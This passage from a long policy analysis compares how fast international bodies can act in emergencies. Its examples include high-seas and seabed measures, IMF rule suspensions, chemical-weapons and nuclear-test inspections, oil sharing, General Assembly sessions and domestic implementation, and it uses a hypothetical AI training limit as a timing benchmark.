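The voting rule and starting date for measures under Article 24 are in Article 23, which governs all decisions under the same part of the agreement. The parties should seek consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting must agree that all efforts to reach consensus have been exhausted, and three-quarters can then adopt the decision. It takes effect 120 days after the meeting. Until then, any party can opt out by objecting in writing, on the ground that the decision conflicts with the agreement or the party's rights under the law of the sea, discriminates against it unjustifiably, or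 is impracticable for it. An objector must take equivalent measures as far as it can. Objections lapse unless renewed every three years, but an emergency measure lasts only two, so an objection to one never needs renewing.

Read literally, Article 23 of the BBNJ Agreement delays even an emergency measure until 120 days after the parties adopt it. The drafters can hardly have wanted this. *Emergency Marine Protected Areas Under the BBNJ Agreement* (2024), which argues for using Article 24 to close damaged areas, assumes that such closures would have "immediate effect". A lawyer could also argue that the 120 days run from a meeting, so they cannot apply to a measure adopted between meetings. But Article 23 makes no exception for emergencies, and a state whose ships had to leave an area would have a reasonable argument for waiting until the 120 days had passed.

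Governments may add to the delay. Singapore's *Intersessional decision-making in respect of emergency measures* (2025), a proposed rule of procedure, would let the parties decide in a virtual meeting after 30 days' notice, though the length of the notice period was not yet settled. Many delegations supported this in the spring of 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026), while one wanted the parties to consider meeting in person first. Under the draft rules, calling an extraordinary meeting would require the support of a majority of the parties. The High Seas Alliance (2025), a coalition of environmental groups, had warned against adding thresholds that Article 24 does not contain.

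The parties have not used the power because their first conference is not until January 2027. They will also have to settle these rules then. In the earlier example of an AI training limit, 30 days' notice and a 120-day wait would bring the total to 257 days, compared with 117 for the council route. If the parties agreed that emergency measures take effect at once, the total would be 137 days.

### Orders to stop seabed mining

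The International Seabed Authority regulates mining of the seabed beyond national waters. Article 162(2)(w) of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention allows the Authority's 36-member Council to issue emergency orders to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, including orders to suspend operations. These orders bind companies more directly than most international decisions do, because each company promises in its contract with the Authority to obey them.

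The Convention originally required a three-quarters majority for an emergency order, and the order lapsed after 30 days unless the Council confirmed it by consensus. In 1994, governments rewrote the mining rules and set aside the provision that contained both requirements. The Council can now issue an order by a two-thirds majority of those voting, unless a majority in one of its chambers objects. The 30-day limit apparently no longer applies, so an order now seems to last until the Council lifts it.

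The chambers are groups of members with a common interest. One consists of four of the largest investors in seabed mining, and any three of them can block an order that all the other members want. These four governments are also the most likely to have a company that would be ordered to stop.

The Authority's Secretary-General can act faster. Under the exploration rules, the Secretary-General can impose temporary measures at once, without a vote, for up to 90 days or until the Council decides what to do. In November 2023 the Secretary-General used this power to tell Greenpeace protesters to stay at least 500 metres from an exploration ship in the Pacific. Governments had presumably expected it to be used against mining companies. The Council has apparently never used its own power, and has had little occasion to, because there is still no commercial mining on the international seabed.

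### Suspending the IMF's own rules

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble. Article XXVII of its founding agreement lets the Executive Board suspend certain rules, mostly on lending and repayment, for up to a year in an emergency or in unforeseen circumstances that threaten the Fund's activities. Suspension requires 85 per cent of the total voting power. The Board of Governors, where every member has a seat, can extend it for up to two more years by the same majority if it finds that the emergency continues. The Executive Board can end the suspension at any time by a simple majority.

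Votes in the IMF depend mainly on how much each member contributes. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, enough to block a suspension on its own. The power to suspend raises few problems of consent, because it frees the Fund from its own rules without putting any new duty on a state.

The 1944 version was much stricter. The Fund's executive directors had to agree unanimously to a suspension, which could last 120 days and be extended once by up to 240 more. The power also covered some of the rules that kept exchange rates fixed. In August 1971 the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold, and the system of fixed rates began to collapse. This was a clear example of unforeseen circumstances, but the Fund did not use the power. Governments let their currencies float in breach of the rules until an amendment made this legal in 1978. Even the maximum suspension of 360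 days would have covered only a small part of that time. The Fund has apparently never used the current version either.

### Measures that go ahead unless a vote stops them

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the treaty. Stopping it requires the votes of three-quarters of all Council members, or 31 of 41. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected may vote. If both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members must vote to stop the inspection, so it goes ahead if nine of them do not.

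Diplomats call the Chemical Weapons Convention's process for challenge inspections a red-light procedure, because an inspection goes ahead unless enough Council members vote to stop it. Members who abstain, stay away or cannot contact their capitals in time therefore make the inspection more likely. The suspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives, and it must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. It can cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. Afterwards, the Council reviews whether the request was an abuse, and if it was, the Council can make the requesting state pay for the inspection.

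Industrial countries used the same idea for oil. They founded the International Energy Agency in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo. If its members as a group lose at least 7 per cent of their normal oil supply, or can expect to, they must cut consumption by 7 per cent and share what is left. The cut rises to 10 per cent if the loss reaches 12 per cent. The procedure starts with the staff:

1. The agency's secretariat finds that the loss has occurred or is likely.
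2. A committee of members meets within 48 hours to check the figures, and reports within another 48.
3. The Governing Board, on which every member sits, meets within 48 hours of that report.
4. Unless the Board votes within another 48 hours to stop, limit or delay the measures, they stand.
5. Governments carry them out within 15 days.

This should take at most 23 days from the finding. The schedule is realistic only because the treaty also obliges members to hold reserve stocks and to keep a programme for cutting demand ready at all times. Under the original voting rules, stopping the measures required the support of 12 of the 16 founding members, who also needed 60 per cent of a vote weighted largely by oil consumption. Any five members could therefore keep the measures in place, and fewer could if they consumed enough oil.

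If the AI training limit worked this way, with staff making the finding and national measures already prepared, the total would be 38 days, including 15 to detect the danger.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, a member that suspects a secret test can request an inspection, and the treaty's 51-member Executive Council must decide within 96 hours. The procedure is called "green-light" because an inspection goes ahead only if the Council approves it. Approval takes 30 votes, so 22 members can prevent an inspection by voting no, abstaining or being absent. Western governments had wanted a "red-light" procedure, in which an inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it. China had insisted on a two-thirds majority in favour, and 30 votes was the compromise.

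Suppose 17 of the 51 members want an inspection, 17 oppose it and 17 abstain. The request fails because 17 votes in favor are not enough. Under the chemical weapons rule, the same inspection would go ahead, because opponents would need 39 votes to stop it and would have only 17.

The treaty makes a nuclear inspection hard to start, but also fairly hard to interrupt once it is under way. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days, and they continue unless a majority of the Council, 26 members, votes within 72 hours to end their work.

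### Who can block and who can force action

The high seas agreement had 100 parties in September 2026, according to the High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). The table's figures apply when every member votes, and those for oil are based on the 1974 membership.

| Power | What the vote does | Votes needed | Who can prevent action | Who can make sure of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
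| High seas emergency measure | Starts it | Three-quarters, about 75 of 100 | About 26 parties; any party can opt out for itself | About 75 parties |
| Seabed emergency order | Starts it | 24 of 36, no chamber opposed | 13 members, or three in a chamber of four | 24 members, if no chamber objects |
| IMF suspension of rules | Starts it | 85% of voting power | The United States alone | Members with 85% of the votes |
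| Nuclear test inspection | Starts it | 30 of 51 | 22 members | 30 members |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Stops it | 31 of 41 | 31 members | One accuser, and 11 members that do not vote to stop it |
| Oil sharing | Stops it | 12 of 16, with 60% of the weighted vote | 12 members with that share | The staff's finding, and five members |

On paper, the chemical weapons and oil procedures are by far the easiest to set in motion, because action goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. Governments accepted this rule for inspections and rationing plans whose details they had already negotiated. They would be much harder to persuade to accept it for a general power to issue orders, since a minority could then impose almost anything on the rest.

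### Unused powers

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has demanded a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. The members of the International Energy Agency never activated the oil-sharing system in its first 50 years. The nuclear test ban treaty is not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of them are missing, including the United States, China and Russia. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

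A power may go unused because it deters violations. A government that wants to hide a chemical weapons plant has to allow for inspectors arriving within days, and may decide that the plant is not worth the risk. But the power would also go unused if everyone had stopped taking it seriously. The best evidence for telling these explanations apart comes from occasions when someone had an obvious reason to use the power.

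One such occasion came in July 2020, when the chemical weapons Executive Council found against Syria and only 12 of its 41 members withheld their support. Even if all 12 had voted to stop a challenge inspection, they would have been 19 votes short, but no country requested one. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain invited the inspectors to Salisbury to identify the poison, but it did not request a challenge inspection in Russia.

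States have good reasons for this reluctance. An accuser that sends inspectors to the wrong building looks foolish and may reveal an intelligence source, and the accused state may demand an inspection in return. In Syria, the organisation's staff were already visiting under other arrangements. After almost 30 years without a request, the first one would also be a much more hostile act than it would have been in 1998. The power may still deter a few governments, but it looks nearly unusable in practice. Occasional inspections on minor questions in the early years might have kept it usable.

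The oil system failed in a different way. Its negotiators had chosen a clear, measurable trigger, but it was based on lost supply, and the problem turned out to be price. After the Iranian revolution of 1979, members as a group lost less than 7 per cent of their supply, so the trigger was not met, but the price of oil more than doubled, partly because buyers panicked. Sweden asked for help under a separate rule for single countries and did not get it.

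Members then came to rely on a less formal measure, releasing their reserve stocks by joint agreement. They did this in 1991, 2005 and 2011, and twice in 2022. In January 1991 they agreed on a plan six days before the bombing of Iraq began and activated it as soon as the bombing started. The sharing system went unused, but the treaty that created it also made governments build up the stocks, and joint releases proved a better way to use them.

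An untouched procedure can also come to life late, as the Iran snapback did ten years after the Security Council adopted it.

### Powers that outlast the emergency

Another reason for governments to be wary of emergency powers is that they may never get rid of them. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) argues in *International authority and the emergency problematique* that international organisations sometimes seize new powers in a crisis, and that these powers tend to become permanent. He calls this a ratchet effect and gives three cases.

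Resolution 1373 is the Security Council's general law against terrorism. The Council used it as a precedent for further general laws in 2004, 2014 and 2017, and states objected less and less.

The second case is SARS, a lung disease that killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003. Under the rules of the time, the World Health Organization could publish only what the affected state had approved. In April 2003, without asking China, it warned travellers to stay away from Hong Kong and the Chinese province of Guangdong, and later extended the warnings to ten areas, including parts of Canada. China was furious, but the outbreak ended within months, and most governments thought the organisation had done well. In 2005 they rewrote the International Health Regulations so that the organisation's Director-General could declare an emergency and advise states on how to respond.

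In the euro crisis, which began in 2010, Greece, Ireland and Portugal needed loans. The European Commission, the European Central Bank and the IMF, known together as the Troika, set the conditions, including details of health care and labour law. In 2011 European governments amended the EU treaty to allow a permanent rescue fund that lends on strict conditions.

Kreuder-Sonnen explains the pattern largely by the power of an organisation's strongest members. The organisation can rarely act so boldly unless they at least tolerate it, and they then have little reason to give up the new authority. Rules that require large majorities make this authority hard to repeal. International courts are weak, and each use of the authority sets a precedent for the next.

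He chose the three cases to show that the effect exists in very different organisations. They cannot show how often it happens, and he does not claim that they do. *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, a summary of his later book in E-International Relations, adds cases where opponents forced a retreat, which he calls rollback. In one, the World Health Organization had to accept new restrictions after critics accused it of overreacting to the 2009 swine flu.

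The other rollback concerns the Security Council's blacklists. After the attacks of September 2001, the Council greatly expanded a system that froze the assets of named terrorism suspects, who had no way to appeal. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the European rules that carried out these sanctions because they violated basic rights. The Council limited its own emergency power in stages. It created an ombudsperson in 2009 to review complaints. Since 2011 it has also used a red-light procedure, under which a suspect whom the ombudsperson recommends removing comes off the list after 60 days unless all 15 members of the sanctions committee agree to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the Council.

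Power alone cannot explain why only the blacklists changed, because the strongest states wanted to keep both the blacklists and the general laws as they were. Kreuder-Sonnen argues that an emergency power survives if its supporters can credibly call it proportionate. The general laws burdened governments, and the main argument over them was in 2004, when fear of terrorism was high. The blacklists took away individuals' right to a hearing, and that dispute peaked between 2006 and 2012, when the fear had faded.

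This is plausible, but it is easy to decide in hindsight which argument was convincing. The European court's judgments may have mattered more than persuasion. They threatened to stop every EU country from enforcing the sanctions, and no court could do that to the general laws.

The ratchet cases also mostly involve powers that organisations improvised or stretched. Kreuder-Sonnen notes that few international organisations have written rules for emergencies. His findings are therefore limited evidence about temporary powers that a treaty defines in advance, most of which have hardly been used. If anything, the cases support writing such powers down, because an organisation that has no legal way to act in a crisis may act anyway, without any agreement on when it must stop.

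### What expiry dates and reviews can do

If a measure has an expiry date, its supporters, rather than its opponents, have to win the next vote. The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so any permanent member can keep them in place by vetoing their removal. But the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions needed the Council to renew its mandate every year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, and the panel closed a month later. The sanctions remained, but nobody at the UN was investigating breaches full-time.

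If an emergency power has no expiry date, then, a single state that favors it can keep it in force after it has served its purpose. An expiry date creates a different risk, that a single state can end a useful measure by blocking its renewal. This risk is greatest when the state under suspicion, or its protector, has a veto over renewal.

The IMF's rules for ending emergency measures are better than most. Starting a suspension takes 85 per cent of the votes, but a simple majority can end it, so a minority cannot keep it going. Under the high seas agreement, ending a measure early seems to require the same three-quarters majority as adopting it, so about 26 parties could keep an unnecessary measure in force for its full two years.

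Renewal can also become routine. The American national emergency over Iran, declared in November 1979, lapses each year unless the president renews it, and every president since has done so. An absolute limit is stricter. An IMF suspension can last at most three years, and after the first year a different body has to find that the emergency continues. The high seas agreement has no such safeguard if the parties can adopt an expired measure again.

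An expiry date also does not erase the precedent a measure sets. The World Health Organization had ended all its SARS travel warnings by the summer of 2003. An automatic end date would have changed nothing, because the organisation's authority grew from the warnings' success. The 2005 rules made the power to issue such warnings permanent, but they also controlled it better by adding limits. The Director-General must consult an emergency committee, and temporary advice expires after three months unless the organisation extends it.

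Reviews are meant to catch measures that are no longer needed, but they depend on information. Kreuder-Sonnen points out that in national emergencies, often only the government can see the intelligence that would show whether the danger has passed, so its opponents struggle to argue that its emergency powers should end. The same could happen in an international body that relied on one government or company for its facts. The parties to the high seas agreement must reconsider an emergency measure at their next meeting, but no rule specifies who must prove that the danger remains. If they reach no decision, the measure apparently continues until it expires. It would be safer to require proof from those who want to continue the measure, as the IMF does by requiring a new finding before an extension.

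## Recommendations to states and instructions to an organisation's own staff

An extraordinary session without emergency powers can still recommend action to states and make decisions about its own organisation.

In the earlier example of an AI training limit, the 60 states could meet within 20 days and recommend a lower limit. There would be no legal delay, so states that chose to follow the recommendation would have the limit in their own rules after 110 days, a week sooner than on the council route. The other states could ignore it indefinitely.

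### Emergency sessions of the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, has the best-known procedure for urgent recommendations. It created the procedure in November 1950, when the Soviet Union was blocking Security Council action on the war in Korea. Under *Uniting for peace* (1950), the Assembly takes up a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting. It may then recommend collective measures, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. If the Assembly is not sitting, it can meet within 24 hours of a request, with at least 12 hours' notice to members.

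A majority of UN members can request an emergency special session, and so can any nine members of the Security Council. The Council's vote is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it. According to Security Council Report's *Security Council Deadlocks and Uniting for Peace*, Britain and France voted in the Council in 1956 against calling a session on their own attack on Egypt, but the session went ahead.

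The Assembly has held 11 of these sessions. The Security Council requested seven and member states requested four, according to the United Nations University's *Uniting for Peace* (2024). Since 1980 the Assembly has usually adjourned the sessions and resumed them at members' request, so the tenth, on the Palestinian territories, has been open since 1997.

The Assembly's recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. The 1950 resolution gave the Assembly no powers beyond those in the Charter, so the Assembly cannot order a state to do anything, however large the majority.

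The session on Ukraine shows how fast the procedure can be. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022 and vetoed a Security Council resolution the next day. On 27 February the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly, which met a day later. On 2 March the Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw, with 141 states in favour and five against (Acheson, 2022, *UN General Assembly condemns Russia’s war on Ukraine and calls for peace*). Russia did not withdraw, and on the fourth anniversary of the invasion the Assembly was still calling for a ceasefire (Gaston, 2026, *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session*).

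Since April 2022 the Assembly has also had to debate every veto within ten working days, unless an emergency session takes up the matter. Gaston describes two such debates in the year to September 2026, one on a Gaza ceasefire and one on attacks on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The Assembly held both on time but adopted no resolution after either. She suggests the Assembly may have missed an opportunity over Hormuz, just as the Council had.

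### Travel advice during Covid-19

The World Health Organization can give advice even faster, because its member states do not have to vote on it. When its Director-General declares an international health emergency, he or she also issues temporary recommendations, which the International Health Regulations define as "non-binding advice".

The Director-General declared Covid-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020. According to *Managing borders during public health emergencies of international concern*, the organisation's emergency committee advised against "any travel or trade restriction" based on the evidence then available, but many states immediately ignored the advice.

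Many states had acted before the advice came. *The adoption of international travel measures*, a study of the pandemic's first year, found that 60 per cent of the organisation's members had already adopted some travel measure by the time of the declaration. This figure overstates how many states went against the advice, because it includes health screening of travellers, the most common measure at first, which usually interferes little with travel. Counts also depend on how a measure is defined. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* gives 96 countries with border measures in early April, fewer than the first study found in January. Even so, the first study concluded that states' actions were largely inconsistent with the initial advice.

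States had followed similar advice more closely during the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2016) found clear information on 187 states. Of these, 43 barred foreigners who had recently been in a badly affected country, and another 15 imposed other substantial restrictions. More than two-thirds did neither. But Ebola spreads through direct contact, and the outbreak was mostly in three countries with few international flights, so most governments had little reason to close their borders. The comparison suggests that states follow advice mainly when they lose little by doing so.

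Canada is a partial exception. Its federal government was reluctant to close the border in early 2020, and its chief public health officer said Canada would be "called to account if we do anything different", according to *Canada’s response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*. If that was the government's real reason, the World Health Organization's non-binding advice influenced Canadian policy for weeks. The delay may have been a mistake. Some provincial premiers argued that it was helping the virus to spread, and in late February the WHO accepted that restrictions could sometimes buy time early in an outbreak. Canada closed its border to most foreigners in March.

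Making the advice binding might have changed little, because the regulations already contained a binding rule on travel restrictions, and it seems to have restrained frightened governments hardly more than the advice did. Under Article 43, a state's own measures must not restrict travel more than reasonable alternatives would, and the state must take account of scientific evidence and the organisation's advice. *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* describes governments imposing travel bans without offering any public health justification. The organisation could not penalise them, and the evidence was uncertain enough that most could claim to be complying.

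### Decisions about the organisation itself

A meeting has much more control over its own organisation than over states. Frowein explains that officials generally may not question whether a resolution is lawful. The table shows three decisions of this kind that took effect at once.

| Decision | Vote | What changed immediately | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a UN force for Suez, 5 November 1956 | 57 to 0, with 19 abstentions | The UN had a military command and a commander | First troops reached Egypt on 15 November |
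| Have OPCW staff identify users of chemical weapons in Syria, 27 June 2018 | 82 to 24 | The staff had a new duty | Investigators began work in June 2019 and first named an attacker in April 2020 |
| Suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council, 7 April 2022 | 93 to 24, with 58 abstentions | Russia lost its membership rights | Czechia took the seat in May |

The Suez force was the UN's first armed peacekeeping force. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October 1956, and Britain and France soon joined the attack. On 2 November an emergency session of the General Assembly called for a ceasefire and a withdrawal. On 4 November it asked the Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, to plan a force that would supervise the ceasefire "with the consent of the nations concerned". The Assembly created the force's command on 5 November and approved the force's functions on 7 November.

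Hammarskjöld told the Assembly that it could set up the force if some states offered troops, but could not station the force in a country without that government's consent. Egypt agreed, and the soldiers arrived ten days after the Assembly created the command. Israel refused to have them on its side of the border. In May 1967 Egypt withdrew its consent and the force had to leave. The Six-Day War began less than three weeks later.

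The OPCW decision of 2018 also followed a veto. A joint inquiry with the UN had named those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria until late 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal. The OPCW's own inspectors could establish that someone had used chemical weapons but had no mandate to say who. On 30 May 2018 Britain and ten other states requested a special session of the Conference, which opened 27 days later. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 71 of 106, and got 82.

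Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the Conference was in effect amending the treaty by a vote. Supporters relied on Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the staff carry out functions that the Conference delegates to them. The supporters had the better argument, because the decision changed what the staff had to investigate and, unlike the Executive Council's 2013 decision, did not give Syria a list of new duties. In November 2018 opponents tried to defeat the budget for the work and lost by 99 votes to 27.

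Syria refused to cooperate with the investigators, who had to rely on interviews, samples and information from other governments. Their first report still led to the suspension of Syria's voting rights in 2021. The 2018 decision took effect in a day, but the investigation took almost two years to produce a result.

Suspending Russia from the Human Rights Council was simpler, because it needed no cooperation from Russia. The General Assembly created the 47-member Council in 2006 and kept the power to suspend, by a two-thirds vote, any member that commits gross and systematic violations of human rights. The Assembly voted to suspend Russia within a week of the first photographs of dead civilians in Bucha, a Ukrainian town that Russian troops had just left. Russia then announced that it was leaving the Council.

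The suspension had no visible effect on the war. It received 93 votes, far fewer than the 141 that the demand for withdrawal had received five weeks earlier. Some governments that abstained said an investigation should come first. Others were probably more willing to criticise Russia than to penalise it.

### How far these powers reach

The main authority on the limits of such decisions is the International Court of Justice's *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962). The case arose after several states, including the Soviet Union and France, refused to pay for UN forces in Suez or the Congo. The General Assembly asked the Court whether the costs were "expenses of the Organization", which Article 17 of the Charter obliges members to share. The Court held by nine votes to five that they were.

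The objecting states had argued that keeping the peace was the Security Council's job and that the Assembly, which could only recommend action, could not make anyone pay for it. The Court agreed that only the Security Council can order coercive action, but found that the Assembly's powers are "not merely hortatory". The Assembly can organise peacekeeping with the consent of the states concerned. Its decisions on the budget and on membership rights take effect by themselves. When it divides the costs among the members, each is legally bound to pay its share, even if it voted against the operation.

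The International Court of Justice also presumed that the UN acts within its powers when its action suits one of its stated purposes. Even if the wrong UN body takes the decision, the organisation may have to pay the resulting bills. An opponent has to overcome the presumption, so a meeting has a lot of room to create inquiries, missions and funds in a crisis.

The Assembly's power over membership rights is limited. It can suspend or expel a state from the UN itself only if the Security Council recommends it, and a permanent member can veto a recommendation against itself. The Assembly could suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council only because it had created that body and written its rules.

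The General Assembly failed to enforce its power over money against the Soviet Union. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member that owes two full years of contributions loses its vote in the Assembly. By the end of 1964 the Soviet Union owed that much, and the United States wanted to apply the rule. To avoid a confrontation, the Assembly went through almost the whole 1964–65 session without formal votes. In August 1965 the United States gave up, and the Soviet Union kept its vote.

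On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN mission in Western Sahara, which had monitored a ceasefire there since 1991, and the mission began to close. The General Assembly debated the veto on 10 and 11 November. Gaston argues in *Beyond the Veto* that the Assembly could preserve the mission's most important functions under its own authority. This has some precedent, because in 1960 an emergency session backed the UN force in the Congo when the Security Council was divided over it. On the Court's reasoning, the Assembly could create a new monitoring body and require every member to help pay for it. But Morocco, which controls most of the territory, would have to let the monitors in.

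### Whether recommendations are worthless

Governments have often ignored the General Assembly's recommendations. It called for Soviet troops to leave Afghanistan in January 1980, and they stayed for nine more years. In 1982 it called on states to cut diplomatic, trade and cultural ties with Israel over the annexation of the Golan Heights, and most of Israel's trading partners ignored the call. Frowein observes that compliance with recommendations is low in many areas. He suspects that international organisations adopt too many of them and suggests that fewer might sometimes be better.

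In autumn 1956, the Assembly held overlapping emergency sessions on Suez and on Hungary, where Soviet troops were crushing an uprising. It had the same powers in both cases and called for foreign troops to withdraw in both. Britain and France stopped fighting within days and left Egypt by Christmas, but Soviet troops stayed in Hungary until 1991.

American pressure was the main reason Britain withdrew and the Soviet Union did not. Britain was running out of foreign currency, and the United States refused to help until it withdrew. Nobody had similar leverage over the Soviet Union. The Assembly's vote alone would probably not have moved Britain, but the UN force made the retreat less humiliating by giving Britain and France somebody to hand over to. The recommendation to states and the instruction to the UN's own staff achieved more together than either would have alone.

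Recommendations can also help a government defend what it wants to do anyway. According to Frowein, an organisation can never accuse a state of acting illegally for following the organisation's own recommendation. Some judges and scholars go further and treat a recommendation as legal permission to act against another member, even in breach of a treaty with that member. This view is disputed, and governments have seldom needed such permission. Frowein notes that most of the sanctions states adopted on the Assembly's recommendation, such as those against South Africa, broke no rule.

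The benefit is therefore mostly political and easy to overstate. Western governments imposed their first sanctions on Russia under their own laws in February 2022, before the Assembly had voted. Most of the 141 states that then voted against the invasion never imposed any sanctions.

There is better evidence that recommendations help states coordinate when they already want to act. In November 2022 the Assembly recommended an international register of the damage Russia had caused in Ukraine. Six months later the Council of Europe set one up in The Hague, and more than 40 governments joined. The recommendation had settled the register's purpose, and the states didn't need Russia's agreement to create it. The nuclear safety meeting of 2012 did something similar on a smaller scale when it revised the guidelines for national reports.

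A body that can only make recommendations to states can still investigate and publish its findings. In January 1957 the General Assembly set up a committee to investigate the events in Hungary. The Hungarian government refused to let the committee in, so it interviewed 111 witnesses in other countries and published a detailed account that June. The report did not get Soviet troops out of Hungary, but it made the official account of the uprising as a counter-revolution much harder to believe abroad.

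## From an international decision to domestic law

When an international body binds a state, companies in that state usually have no new duty that its courts would enforce until domestic law creates one. In the earlier example of an AI training limit, creating that duty in domestic law took 90 of the 117 days on the council route. A state that never does this breaks its treaty obligations, and under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention it cannot use its own laws as an excuse.

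A few constitutions shorten this step. Under the Dutch constitution, some decisions of international organisations bind everyone as soon as the government publishes them, but prosecutors still need a national law that sets a penalty.

### Three ways to carry out a decision

The fastest way to bring an international decision into domestic law is a standing statute, which lets the executive carry out future decisions. Under section 5 of the United Nations Participation Act of 1945, the US president may restrict trade and communications with a foreign country or its nationals when the Security Council orders sanctions under Article 41 of the Charter. Anyone who wilfully breaks the president's order commits a crime. Britain's United Nations Act 1946 gives ministers a similar power, which they use through an Order in Council, a decree that needs no vote in Parliament.

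The European Union carries out UN sanctions for all 27 of its members. Their governments agree unanimously on a decision and then adopt a regulation. The regulation binds companies directly, though each country sets its own penalties.

If no such power exists but an agency has general authority over the subject, the agency can write a new regulation. In the United States it normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and answer them. If no agency has authority, the legislature must pass a new law, and an agency may then have to write regulations under it.

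| Route | International decision | Domestic rule | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing statute, United States | Embargo on Iraq, 6 August 1990 | Executive order, 9 August 1990 | 3 days |
| Standing statute, Britain | Resolution 1373 on terrorism, 28 September 2001 | Order in force, 10 October 2001 | 12 days |
| EU sanctions regulation | Return of sanctions on Iran, end of 27 September 2025 | Regulation, 29 September 2025 | 2 days |
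| New agency regulation, United States | Methyl bromide exemptions, March 2004 | Final rule, December 2004 | 9 months |
| New legislation, United States | Chemical Weapons Convention in force, April 1997 | Act of Congress, October 1998; regulations, December 1999 | 18 months, then 14 more |

Two of the fast cases had a head start. The EU had a month's notice that the Iran sanctions might return, and President George H. W. Bush had already banned most trade with Iraq on the day of the invasion, under a separate emergency law. The last row is more worrying, because the United States had pressed for the chemical weapons treaty, yet its chemical companies did not start declaring their plants under it until 2000.

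A parliament can legislate quickly when it is alarmed. In January 2010 Britain's Supreme Court struck down an order, made under the 1946 act, that froze terrorism suspects' assets, because the act's general wording did not let ministers override basic rights. Parliament passed a temporary replacement two weeks later. But it was only restoring rules that banks already applied, which is much easier than writing new ones for an unfamiliar industry.

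The American and British statutes also have gaps. Both cover only measures that the Security Council orders under Article 41, so neither could be used to carry out a decision by an AI treaty's own council. The American statute allows the president to act but does not require it. It deals mainly with foreign trade and communications, and would not obviously allow a president to stop an American company from training a model in an American data centre.

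Private citizens can rarely fill these gaps by going to court. After the International Court of Justice's opinion on Namibia, campaigners sued to stop US officials from dealing with South Africa over Namibian seal furs. An appeals court ruled against them in 1976 because the Security Council's resolution was addressed to governments and gave individuals no rights to enforce. Congress can also deliberately override an international decision. In 1971 it voted to allow imports of Rhodesian chrome despite the UN embargo, and the courts let the law stand.

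### Methyl bromide in an American court

*Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Randolph, 2006), usually called NRDC v. EPA, mainly concerned whether an American court would enforce the decisions about exemptions from the methyl bromide ban that the parties to the Montreal Protocol made at their extraordinary meeting in March 2004.

The meeting accepted that American users had a critical need for 8,942 tonnes in 2005. It allowed 7,659 tonnes of new production and imports, with the rest to come from existing stocks. It also said each country "should ensure" that it applied certain conditions, such as permitting new production only if stocks were insufficient. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a rule in August and issued it on 23 December, nine days before the ban began.

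The EPA's rule allowed the full 7,659 tonnes without subtracting any more of the stocks, which seem to have been at least as large as the American allocation. It also let other users draw on those stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the rule broke the parties' decisions and was therefore illegal. Its expert expected the permitted production to cause more than ten deaths and 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer.

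The group argued, reasonably, that the parties' decisions set the limits of the EPA's power. The Clean Air Act let the agency grant exemptions only to the extent that they were consistent with the Protocol, and the Protocol left it to the parties to decide what to permit.

The court disagreed, for reasons that Randolph set out in the main opinion:

- The Protocol says nothing about the conditions for an exemption, and nothing in it suggests that later decisions bind domestic courts. The parties had only made an "agreement to agree".
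- A court may use later decisions to interpret an unclear term in a treaty, but these decisions filled a gap where the treaty had no terms at all.
- The other parties did not complain about the American rule when they met again, which suggests that they expected to enforce their decisions by negotiation.

A constitutional worry lay behind these points. If the decisions were law, Congress had either handed lawmaking to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. Randolph gave the example of a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If diplomats later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, nobody would think that American law had changed. The court avoided ruling on whether such a delegation would be unconstitutional by treating the decisions as political commitments. Even so, the suggestion that it might be unconstitutional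 was what caught lawyers' attention at the time, according to *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris.

In a separate opinion, Judge Harry Edwards called the holding "precise and limited", and it leaves several questions open. The court did not have to decide what would happen if an agency exceeded the parties' figure, because the EPA had stayed within the 7,659 tonnes. If the EPA had exceeded it, the group could have relied on the Protocol's own ban, which applies except where the parties permit otherwise.

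The ruling also might not apply to adjustments of the Protocol's limits. The Clean Air Act defines the Protocol to include adjustments that the parties adopt, and both sides agreed that the 2004 decisions were not adjustments. For methyl bromide, however, Congress told the EPA to follow the phase-out schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998" and barred it from setting a stricter one. If the parties had sped up the phase-out after that date, the EPA could not have used this provision to follow them.

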